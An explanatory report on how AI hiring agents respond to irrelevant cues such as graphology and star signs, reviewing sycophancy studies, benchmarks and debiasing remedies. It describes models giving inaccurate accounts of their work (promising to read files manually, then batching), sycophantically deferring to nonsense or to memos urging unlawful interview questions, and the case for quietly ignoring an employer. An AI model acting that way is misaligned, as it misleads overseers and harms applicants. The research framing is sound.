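BullshitBench, which Arena has described, tests whether models object to questions built on nonsense. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every developer accepted such questions at least half the time until late 2025, when new Claude models began to push back more than 70% of the time. Developers can evidently reduce the problem, but a popular myth may be harder for models to challenge than nonsense, because many sensible people ask questions that assume it.

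### Agents that write papers for pseudoscience

*PseudoBench* (2026) tests agents on longer tasks that depend entirely on an assumed premise. Its 200 claims, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine, are either untestable or contrary to well-established science. Each comes with a few sentences of supposed evidence. Seven agents had to plan research on each claim, write code, produce figures and compile a finished paper. Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and the other six agents ran on GPT-5.4.

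A judge model rated each paper on 14 criteria in three groups. Quality (*Q*) covers matters such as structure and formatting. Alignment (*A*) measures how faithfully the paper keeps to the original claim and its evidence, and persuasiveness (*P*) measures how scientific it makes the claim look. Each group gets a score from 0 to 100. The average of the three is the hazard score, and the agent's resistance is

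*R* = 100 − (*Q* + *A* + *P*) / 3

The best resistance score was 27.4 and the worst 15.4. No agent explicitly refused more than 4% of the tasks, and five of the seven refused none. *PseudoBench* also counts a paper as an implicit refusal if it gets the lowest possible rating for preserving the claim, and these made up between 1.5% and 13.4% of the remaining papers. Both extremes came from agents running on GPT-5.4, so the software around a model can affect how often it resists.

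The resistance score is seriously flawed because good writing lowers it. An agent that wrote a flawless paper refuting the claim would score 100 for quality and could score zero for alignment and persuasiveness, but its resistance would be only 66.7. A badly written paper that scored zero for quality and fully supported the claim would get 33.3, which is higher than any of the seven agents scored. However, the flaw doesn't explain the poor results, because resistance still ranges only from about 18 to 34 if we leave out quality and average the other two scores.

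The instructions are a bigger problem for inferring what the agents believed. The researchers told the agents to favour methods and writing strategies that supported the claim, and added, "Do not turn the task into an external truth-checking exercise". They therefore reran all 200 tasks on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a neutral prompt that omitted these instructions. Alignment fell from 77.6 to 42.5 and persuasiveness from 74.2 to 19.7, while implicit refusals rose from 7.0% to 48.5%. Much of the original result apparently came from the agents following instructions. The flaw in the score matters more under the neutral prompt, where leaving out quality raises Codex's resistance from the official 49.6 to 68.9.

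*PseudoBench* describes the other 51.5% of the neutral-prompt papers as supporting pseudoscience. That is too strong, because a paper could greatly weaken the claim and still avoid the lowest rating. Even if every implicit refusal scored zero for persuasiveness, the remaining papers would average only about 38 out of 100 (19.7 / 0.515).

The agents preserved claims about physics, engineering and earth science more faithfully than claims about mathematics or mystical energy. The researchers suggest that claims are harder to resist when they resemble real science but are difficult to check. By that reasoning, a graphologist's report with technical vocabulary and numerical ratings might influence an agent hiring an accountant more than a star sign would. But *PseudoBench* didn't ask the models whether they believed the claims, and writing a one-sided paper on request is a different task from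 deciding whom to hire.

### Wanting to please and being persuaded

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to go along with what the user appears to believe or want. The usual explanation is that developers train models on human ratings, and people rate agreement highly. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* gives a similar explanation for why older models complied with illogical medical requests although they had the knowledge to object.

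Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, offer a different explanation, that models give too much weight to any claim they read. They took multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models often switched to the wrong answer when the user made the claim, but far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source. When the user and a source presented as more trustworthy backed different wrong answers, the models that switched usually followed the source.

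The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. This made little difference, which is hard to explain if the models were trying to please the user. The result is weaker evidence about hiring, because the models in both groups were also told that their score depended only on factual correctness, while an employer who wants graphology used is asking the model to rely on it.

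If Shapira and colleagues are right, an employer's remark could change what an agent predicts as well as what it is willing to do. Some change in the prediction is reasonable, since the employer might have evidence. *BASIL* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to calculate how much a model should change its probability, and the same method can be applied to graphology. Suppose a model assigns a 2% probability to the claim that handwriting predicts performance at this firm. It also assigns a probability of 0.9 to an employer recommending graphology if it works and 0.6 if it doesn't, because many people trust methods that don't work. The recommendation then multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the probability to about 3%. To justify 30%, the employer would have to be about 21 times as likely to recommend graphology if it works as if it doesn't.

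Agents may also have more opportunities to give in than chatbots. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that extra turns and chances to reconsider made models about 11 percentage points more inclined to accept claims as true, whether or not the models used reasoning. A recruiter who comments on a draft shortlist gives the agent a chance to reconsider.

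### A test with four conditions

To separate deference from prediction, researchers can keep the applicants' files the same and change what the employer says. Suppose every file contains a graphologist's report on a copied passage. In one version of each file, the report describes the applicant as careful and reliable, and in the other as hasty and careless. The agent makes its shortlist under four conditions:

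- **Cue only:** The employer doesn't mention the reports.
- **Endorsed:** The employer says that handwriting is a good guide to character and that the firm likes to take it into account.
- **Accuracy:** The employer wants the applicants most likely to get a good performance rating after a year. The agent should use whatever information it considers predictive and ignore the rest.
- **Forbidden:** The employer tells the agent not to use the handwriting reports.

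The table gives invented cue effects for an agent with only one reason to use the report. The effects are in percentage points in favour of the "careful" version.

| Condition | Prediction | Deference | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue only | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Endorsed | 5 | 12 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Forbidden | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If the employer asks for accuracy and leaves the choice of evidence to the agent, an agent that used the handwriting report only out of deference has a reason to stop. An agent that thinks handwriting predicts performance has no such reason. The employer has to state explicitly that the agent can choose the evidence. If the employer merely asked for the best performers, a deferential agent could assume that the firm had ordered the reports because they help.

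The ban on using the report is meant to identify association. An agent that uses the report deliberately, whether to predict or to defer, can stop when told to. But if the word "careful" just makes the whole file look like a better match for accounting, the agent may not be able to remove the word's influence.

Real results will probably be mixed. For example, if the effect is 6 points with the cue alone and 3 points in the accuracy condition, deference could explain about half of it, and prediction or association could explain the rest.

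A large effect in the endorsed condition could mean that the employer persuaded the agent or that the agent is deferring to the employer. To distinguish these, researchers can give the model the same endorsement in a separate session and ask for each applicant's probability of success. If the endorsement widens the gap between the probabilities for the "careful" and "careless" versions, the model has changed its prediction. If the probabilities stay the same but the shortlist changes, the model is deferring.

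The form of the endorsement also affects how models respond. In *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026), 18 models acted as hiring managers and selected 25 interview questions from a bank of 200, 50 of them unlawful under US federal law. Without pressure from the organisation, unlawful questions made up at most 6.6% of any model's selections on average. The rate rose when the prompt included a memo encouraging such questions, and it rose more when the memo cited company policy or an insurer's requirements than when it came from an individual manager. With the insurer's memo, 41.7% of GPT-4o-mini's selections were unlawful, compared with the 25% expected from random selection, so the model was actively following the memo. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 0.6%. A handwriting test should therefore include both a manager's remark and a written policy, and researchers shouldn't assume that results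 from older models apply to newer ones.

A handwriting report can still affect an agent's decisions after the employer bans it, either through association or because the model fails to follow the instruction. In *HireWatch*, telling models to comply with the law reduced violations but didn't eliminate them. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes a model that promises to read each file manually and then hands the work to a batch tool. An agent could likewise promise to ignore the handwriting reports and then use them. To separate these causes, researchers can run another set of cases in which the employer bans something useful, such as the applicant's reference. If the banned reference and the banned handwriting report each keep a quarter of their normal influence, the agent is probably just bad at ignoring information.

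Comparing the cue effect in two conditions takes more data than measuring it in one, because both estimates contain random error. If 10% of pairs are discordant, detecting a 2.4-point difference between the cue-only and accuracy conditions with 80% power takes about 2,700 pairs per condition, twice the number needed to detect a cue effect of that size in one condition.

### Should the agent obey?

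If the employer really wants graphology used and the agent has good reason to think it worthless, there is still a reasonable case for obeying. The employer is responsible for the hiring policy, and applicants, employees or courts can challenge it. If the agent quietly left the reports out, the employer would believe that graphology had produced the shortlist and might credit it for any good accountants hired. The agent could also be wrong. An agent that overrules employers about handwriting might also overrule them about Myers-Briggs types, where the evidence is less one-sided, or ignore a firm's own data about what works there.

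Obeying the request might also do very little harm if the employer uses handwriting only to break ties, but the harm grows quickly as the handwriting reports get more weight. Suppose the firm's usual score correlates at 0.5 with performance, and the employer averages it with a handwriting score that varies equally widely but is unrelated to either. The correlation with performance falls to 0.5 / √2, or about 0.35. Under standard assumptions, the firm loses about 29% of the improvement in performance it would get from selecting people by its usual score alone.

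The employer presumably wants good accountants and thinks graphology will help find them. An agent that follows the instruction without comment helps the employer undermine that goal. The decision also affects the applicants, who didn't choose the method. By the standard of discriminant validity in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, a judgment of someone's handwriting shouldn't affect the decision. If many firms use the same agent, the same people could be rejected repeatedly because of their handwriting. Some of them may have a tremor or another disability that affects how they write, which could make the policy unlawful.

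When an employer asks an agent to use graphology to shortlist applicants, doing so without comment is harder to justify than doing so after raising the problem. The agent can tell the employer that graphology has failed its tests, show how the shortlist would look without it, and ask whether to continue. If the employer still wants it and the policy is lawful, following the instruction openly seems better than secretly ignoring it, although someone who gives more weight to the applicants' interests could reasonably want the agent to refuse. If the policy is unlawful, the agent should refuse.

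An evaluation should therefore not treat every cue effect in the endorsed condition as a failure. One agent may warn the employer and then give the reports the requested weight, while another uses them without warning the employer. Both may choose the same five applicants, so researchers should record the warning separately from the decision. They should also check whether the agent gave the reports more weight than the employer requested, because an instruction to break ties by handwriting doesn't justify rejecting a better-qualified applicant.

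## Reducing the use of such cues and checking that it worked

If the firm in the worked example finds that its agent prefers Virgos over Leos by 2.4 points, the obvious remedy is to delete star signs from the agent's input. A firm that can do this cleanly may not need another remedy. The others matter when the cue is mixed with information the agent needs, or when someone might mention it later.

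### Removing the field

To keep an agent from using star signs, the firm can hide them from it. This means removing the star sign column, dates of birth (from which a model can work out the sign) and remarks such as "typical Virgo" in cover letters. An agent that writes its own database queries could still retrieve a column that the prompt leaves out, so the firm should also block its access to those fields. If a letter is handwritten, the firm can give the agent only a typed copy.

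Anonymising often fails to hide other traits. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models résumés without names that listed details such as languages and hobbies. The models identified the candidates' ethnicity and gender with F1 scores above 0.9, where 1 is perfect. They also tended to favour résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, although all the résumés for a job had the same qualifications. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.97 on ethnicity when languages were the only added detail, compared with 0.13 when there were no added details.

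Star signs should be easier to hide, because languages and hobbies reveal almost nothing about a person's birthday. The firm can check by asking the model to guess each applicant's sign from the cleaned file. If the model guesses correctly much more often than one time in twelve, something in the files still reveals the sign.

The firm has to remove the cue before the model reads the file. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. Including race and gender moved the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.34 for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. The researchers then put a redacted copy into the same conversation and told the model to imagine it had never seen the original.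 Differences between demographic groups were no longer significant, but the log-odds were now even further from those of the answers given without race and gender, by 3.81 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.25 for GPT-4.1.

Putting the redacted case to a fresh copy of the model worked much better. When the researchers showed the models this copy's answer, the models mostly followed it, and their decisions came closer to the blind ones than under any other remedy. But when the models had to choose whether to consult the copy, they did so in at most 35% of cases, and the cases they sent often contained pronouns that revealed the person's gender. A firm should therefore redact cases with ordinary software instead of leaving it to the agent.

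### Scoring before the cue is visible

If the agent eventually has to see the complete file, the firm can make it score the applicants first. In the first session, the agent sees only qualifications, experience and references, and rates each applicant from 1 to 5 on several written criteria. A program stores the scores. In a later session, the agent gets the rest of the file, for example to write to the applicants, but can't change the scores.

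Written criteria offer much less protection if the cue is already in the model's context. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, asked five open-weight models to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. Reviews of irrelevant features, such as the packaging, more than doubled the probability of a wrong choice. Praise for a wrong product raised the probability that the models chose it by 19 percentage points, and criticism raised it by 17. If hiring agents behave in the same way, a graphologist's report could help an applicant by drawing attention to them, even if the report was unfavorable.

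*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) also found large differences between racial groups, here among real applicants, despite written criteria. The researchers removed personal details from about 10,000 applications and had nine general-purpose models score them on six criteria. The prompt told the models not to judge candidates by race or other protected attributes. For each model, the researchers divided the selection rate of the least-selected racial group by that of the most-selected one. This *impact ratio* ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, where 1 means equal rates. The researchers didn't adjust for qualifications, so real differences between the applicants may explain part of the gap. They also work for Eightfold, which sells a competing hiring model that did better in the comparison.

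Small differences in scores can matter a lot near a cutoff. Tan and colleagues had models score 41 résumés for each job. The résumés differed only in irrelevant details, so they should all have tied for the top score. When the models gave no reasons, the average demographic group had a résumé with the top score in only about 30% of jobs. Asking for a short explanation before the score didn't reliably help.

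None of these experiments stored the scores before revealing the cue. Zheng and colleagues suggest making the final decision in a fresh context that contains only the relevant facts, but didn't test this. Storing the scores first should prevent a star sign from influencing them, but the agent could still use the sign afterwards. If three applicants have 17 points and only one place remains, an agent that can see their signs may favour a Virgo. The firm should settle ties by a rule it chose in advance, such as a lottery. If it lets the agent override the scores, it should log all overrides and check whether they favour particular signs.

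### Telling the model to ignore the cue

An instruction is easier to add than a new scoring process, but its effects are less predictable. Christian and Mazor tested three instructions on the same 65 decisions. The table shows how far, in log-odds, the models' answers were from their blind answers.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
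| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions mostly reduced the differences between demographic groups, but all three moved the answers further from the blind ones, partly by making the models answer yes more often. The shifts weren't equal across applicants, so they matter even to a firm with a fixed number of places, which could ignore a shift that affected everyone equally. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured men without the instructions but favoured women when told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender.

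An instruction that works in a simple test can also fail in a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés with names that suggested different races and genders. They tried four anti-bias instructions, from a brief legal reminder to a detailed explanation of fair hiring. In the simple version, the differences between groups were close to zero. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, Mistral Small 24B's preference for Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

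Both versions gave the models an anti-bias instruction, so these results show that the instruction didn't eliminate the biases, but they don't show whether it reduced them. The biases favoured Black and female candidates. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) later found biases in the same direction, along with a penalty for disabled candidates.

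Asking models to reason before answering doesn't reliably help. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, it removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), Shaw, Hahn and colleagues found that reasoning reduced the influence of irrelevant anecdotes on moral choices. Telling models to ignore the anecdotes didn't consistently help, and it increased the anecdotes' influence on two small models. Zheng and colleagues found that reasoning made one model, Qwen3-32B, more sensitive to irrelevant text.

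An instruction can also appear to reduce a cue's effect by changing decisions in general. Zheng and colleagues gave models irrelevant accounts of things going wrong, which made their decisions more cautious. A reminder to read critically reduced this effect by about 37%. But it also made the models more cautious when they hadn't read any account, which narrowed the gap between decisions made with and without one.

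The same could happen with star signs. Suppose an instruction makes the agent stricter, so that it shortlists 13.6% of Virgos instead of 27.2%, and 12.4% of Leos instead of 24.8%. The cue effect has halved, from 2.4 percentage points to 1.2, but Virgos are still about 10% more likely than Leos to be shortlisted. Researchers should therefore report both rates as well as the difference.

The prompt to correct unsupported assumptions worked well on teachers' questions, but that experiment scored the models' corrections, not their decisions.

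### Reminding the model of its own belief

The firm can include the model's own stated view in the hiring prompt instead of forbidding the cue. The firm first asks the model in a separate session whether star signs predict job performance, then adds the answer to the prompt: "You have said that star signs do not predict job performance."

In the closest experiment, reported in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked three models how traits such as age, education and openness affect people's willingness to trust others. The models then played 50 characters with different traits in the Trust Game. Each character had $10 and could send any part of it to another player. The other player received triple the amount sent and decided how much to return.

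The researchers compared the models' predictions with the amounts their characters sent. They then repeated the game with each model's own beliefs in the prompt, and again with altered versions of those beliefs. The table shows how closely the ranking of characters by amount sent matched the ranking implied by the beliefs, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The last two rows compare the amounts with the altered beliefs.

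| Beliefs in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 1.00 | 0.80 | under 0.01 |
| Slightly altered | −0.14 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Heavily altered | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Restating a model's own beliefs improved the match between its predictions and its portrayals for both Llama models and worsened it for Gemma. Imposed beliefs usually led to a worse match than no beliefs. These figures are imprecise, because each is a median over a few traits, and a trait with only two values can score only 1 or −1. The models were also playing characters rather than judging applicants, so the results show only whether they portrayed people consistently with their predictions.

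If the pattern carries over to hiring, the firm should ask the model what it believes before writing the reminder. The reminder restates the belief of a model that predicts equal performance from Leos and Virgos, but it may not work on a model that expects three more good accountants per hundred among Virgos, where it would impose a belief the model doesn't hold.

Reminding models of 16 ranked values often backfired, but a single claim may work better. In Aggarwal's forecasting experiment, models almost never made a forecast after judging the price unpredictable. A hiring agent could likewise judge which fields predict performance before it opens the files.

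The reminder also reveals to the model what the researchers are testing. This matters less than in an ordinary evaluation, as long as the firm keeps the reminder in the prompt when it deploys the agent.

### Editing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks also edited the models' *activations*, the numbers that represent the text at each layer, so that the models could no longer use race or gender in their decisions. At each layer, they averaged the activations for texts about two groups, such as men and women, and took the difference. After rescaling, this gave a direction **u** along which the groups differed. They also calculated *b*, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along that direction. While the model read a résumé, they replaced every activation **v** with

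**v**′ = **v** − (⟨**v**, **u**⟩ − *b*) **u**

where ⟨**v**, **u**⟩ is the position of **v** along **u**. If texts about men average 3 along this direction and texts about women average 1, *b* is 2. The edit moves every activation to 2 along that direction and leaves the others unchanged.

The edit reduced racial and gender gaps in four open-weight models to less than 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and typically to less than one. It also worked when only a college affiliation suggested the candidate's race, even though the researchers had found the directions using other texts. The edited models scored 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

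These are good results for gaps of around 10 points, but a star-sign effect of 2.4 points would meet the 2.5-point limit without any edit. The method might also remove information that an accounting firm wants the model to use, because the direction that separates Virgos from Leos could overlap with the one that separates careful people from careless ones. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) shows that such directions can affect decisions: steering models along an internal "expertise" direction changed their hiring rates. After an edit, researchers should check that the model still favors applicants whose references describe careful work. A firm that uses a closed model through its developer's service can't make such edits.

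Internal methods were much less successful in a medical study. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on 400 patient cases, 144 of which needed urgent attention. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, flagged only 65 of the 144. Yet a simple classifier using the model's activations separated urgent from non-urgent cases with an AUROC of 0.982, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of the four internal methods corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had flagged. Another method identified thousands of internal features associated with urgent cases, but changing the top 20 did not affect any answer.

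The gap between what the model represented and what it did is probably smaller than those figures suggest. When the researchers used a better program to interpret the written answers, the model's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%. The classifier's score may also be inflated, because doctors wrote 132 of the 144 urgent cases, while 188 of the 256 non-urgent ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only distinguished these two sources would score about 0.83. But neither problem explains why the edits corrected so few errors.

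Karvonen and Marks stopped information from influencing a decision by removing it at every layer. Erasing the difference between Virgo and Leo would be a similar task. Basu and colleagues instead tried to make a model act on information it was neglecting, and most of their edits changed only one layer, so later layers may have compensated for the change. Their medical results are a reason to expect less from strengthening the model's disbelief in astrology until it determines the shortlist, since that also means getting the model to act on information it neglects.

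### Why a non-significant retest isn't enough

After trying a remedy, the firm needs to test the agent again. If the firm removed the field, the two versions of each file are identical, so the guessing test is more useful than the paired-variant test. For the other remedies, the firm should repeat the paired-variant test on new applicants, with the same company description and selectivity as in real use.

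A non-significant result on the retest doesn't show that the fix worked. Suppose the firm retests only 200 pairs, of which 20 are discordant, and 12 of those favour the Virgo. The cue effect is 2 points, almost as large as before, but McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.37. The sample was too small to detect the effect. Even a result of exactly zero leaves some uncertainty. When one of Basu and colleagues' methods corrected none of the 79 missed cases, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate still extended to 4.6%.

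An *equivalence test* instead checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. Before the retest, the firm chooses a margin, the largest effect it would consider negligible. It then tests two hypotheses, that the true effect favours Virgos by at least the margin and that it favours Leos by at least the margin. If it rejects both at the 0.05 level, it can conclude that the effect lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

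Suppose the firm retests 2,400 pairs. About 5% of them, or 120, are discordant, and about 65 favour the Virgo and 55 the Leo. The remaining effect is about 0.4 points. With *p* as the share of discordant pairs, *δ* as the effect and *n* as the number of pairs, the standard error is

√((*p* − *δ*²) / *n*) = √((0.05 − 0.004²) / 2,400) ≈ 0.0046

or 0.46 points. The 90% interval is 0.4 ± 1.645 × 0.46, which runs from about −0.35 to 1.15 points. It lies within a margin of 1.5 points, so the agent passes at that margin. It extends beyond a margin of 1 point, so the agent fails at that one. Failing doesn't show that the effect exceeds 1 point, only that the firm hasn't ruled it out.

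The outcome therefore depends on the margin, which the firm should choose before seeing the interval. An average effect of 1.5 points means 7.5 points for each borderline applicant if only a fifth of applicants are borderline and the sign affects nobody else. A margin of 1 point, or 5 points for borderline applicants, is easier to defend but requires more data. If 5% of pairs are discordant, the firm needs about 4,300 pairs for an 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero, and about 8,600 when it is 0.4 points.

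Passing also doesn't prove that the remedy caused the improvement, because the original effect may have been smaller than it looked. The original test of 1,000 pairs found an effect of 2.4 points with a standard error of about 1. The drop to 0.4 is 2 points, with a standard error of √(1² + 0.46²), or 1.1, which gives a p-value of about 0.07. A firm can check whether the remedy works by testing the agent with and without it on the same new applicants.

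### What hiring audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), the audit must calculate the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic category, then divide it by the rate for the most-selected category. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reports that the audit also covers combinations of these categories, such as Asian women.

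A tool could pass this audit while relying heavily on star signs. Suppose it selects 30% of women and 27% of men, an impact ratio of 0.90, and then starts rejecting every Leo. If Leos make up a twelfth of each group, the rates fall to 27.5% and 24.75%, and the ratio stays at 0.90. The audit would also miss a preference for certain Chinese zodiac animals that favoured younger applicants, because the required categories don't include age.

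Adding star signs to the list of categories wouldn't be enough either. In the worked example, the agent shortlisted 24.8% of Leo versions and 27.2% of Virgo versions, a ratio of 0.91. The usual warning threshold is 0.80, from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule". A preference could decide many borderline cases and still leave the ratio above that threshold.

These audits also compare different people, so their ratios reflect both the tool's behaviour and differences between the applicants. A paired-variant test changes only the cue, so it can detect an effect of two or three points. The required calculations would not lead an auditor to run this test for star signs, so an employer who wants to know whether they affect the tool would have to ask for it.
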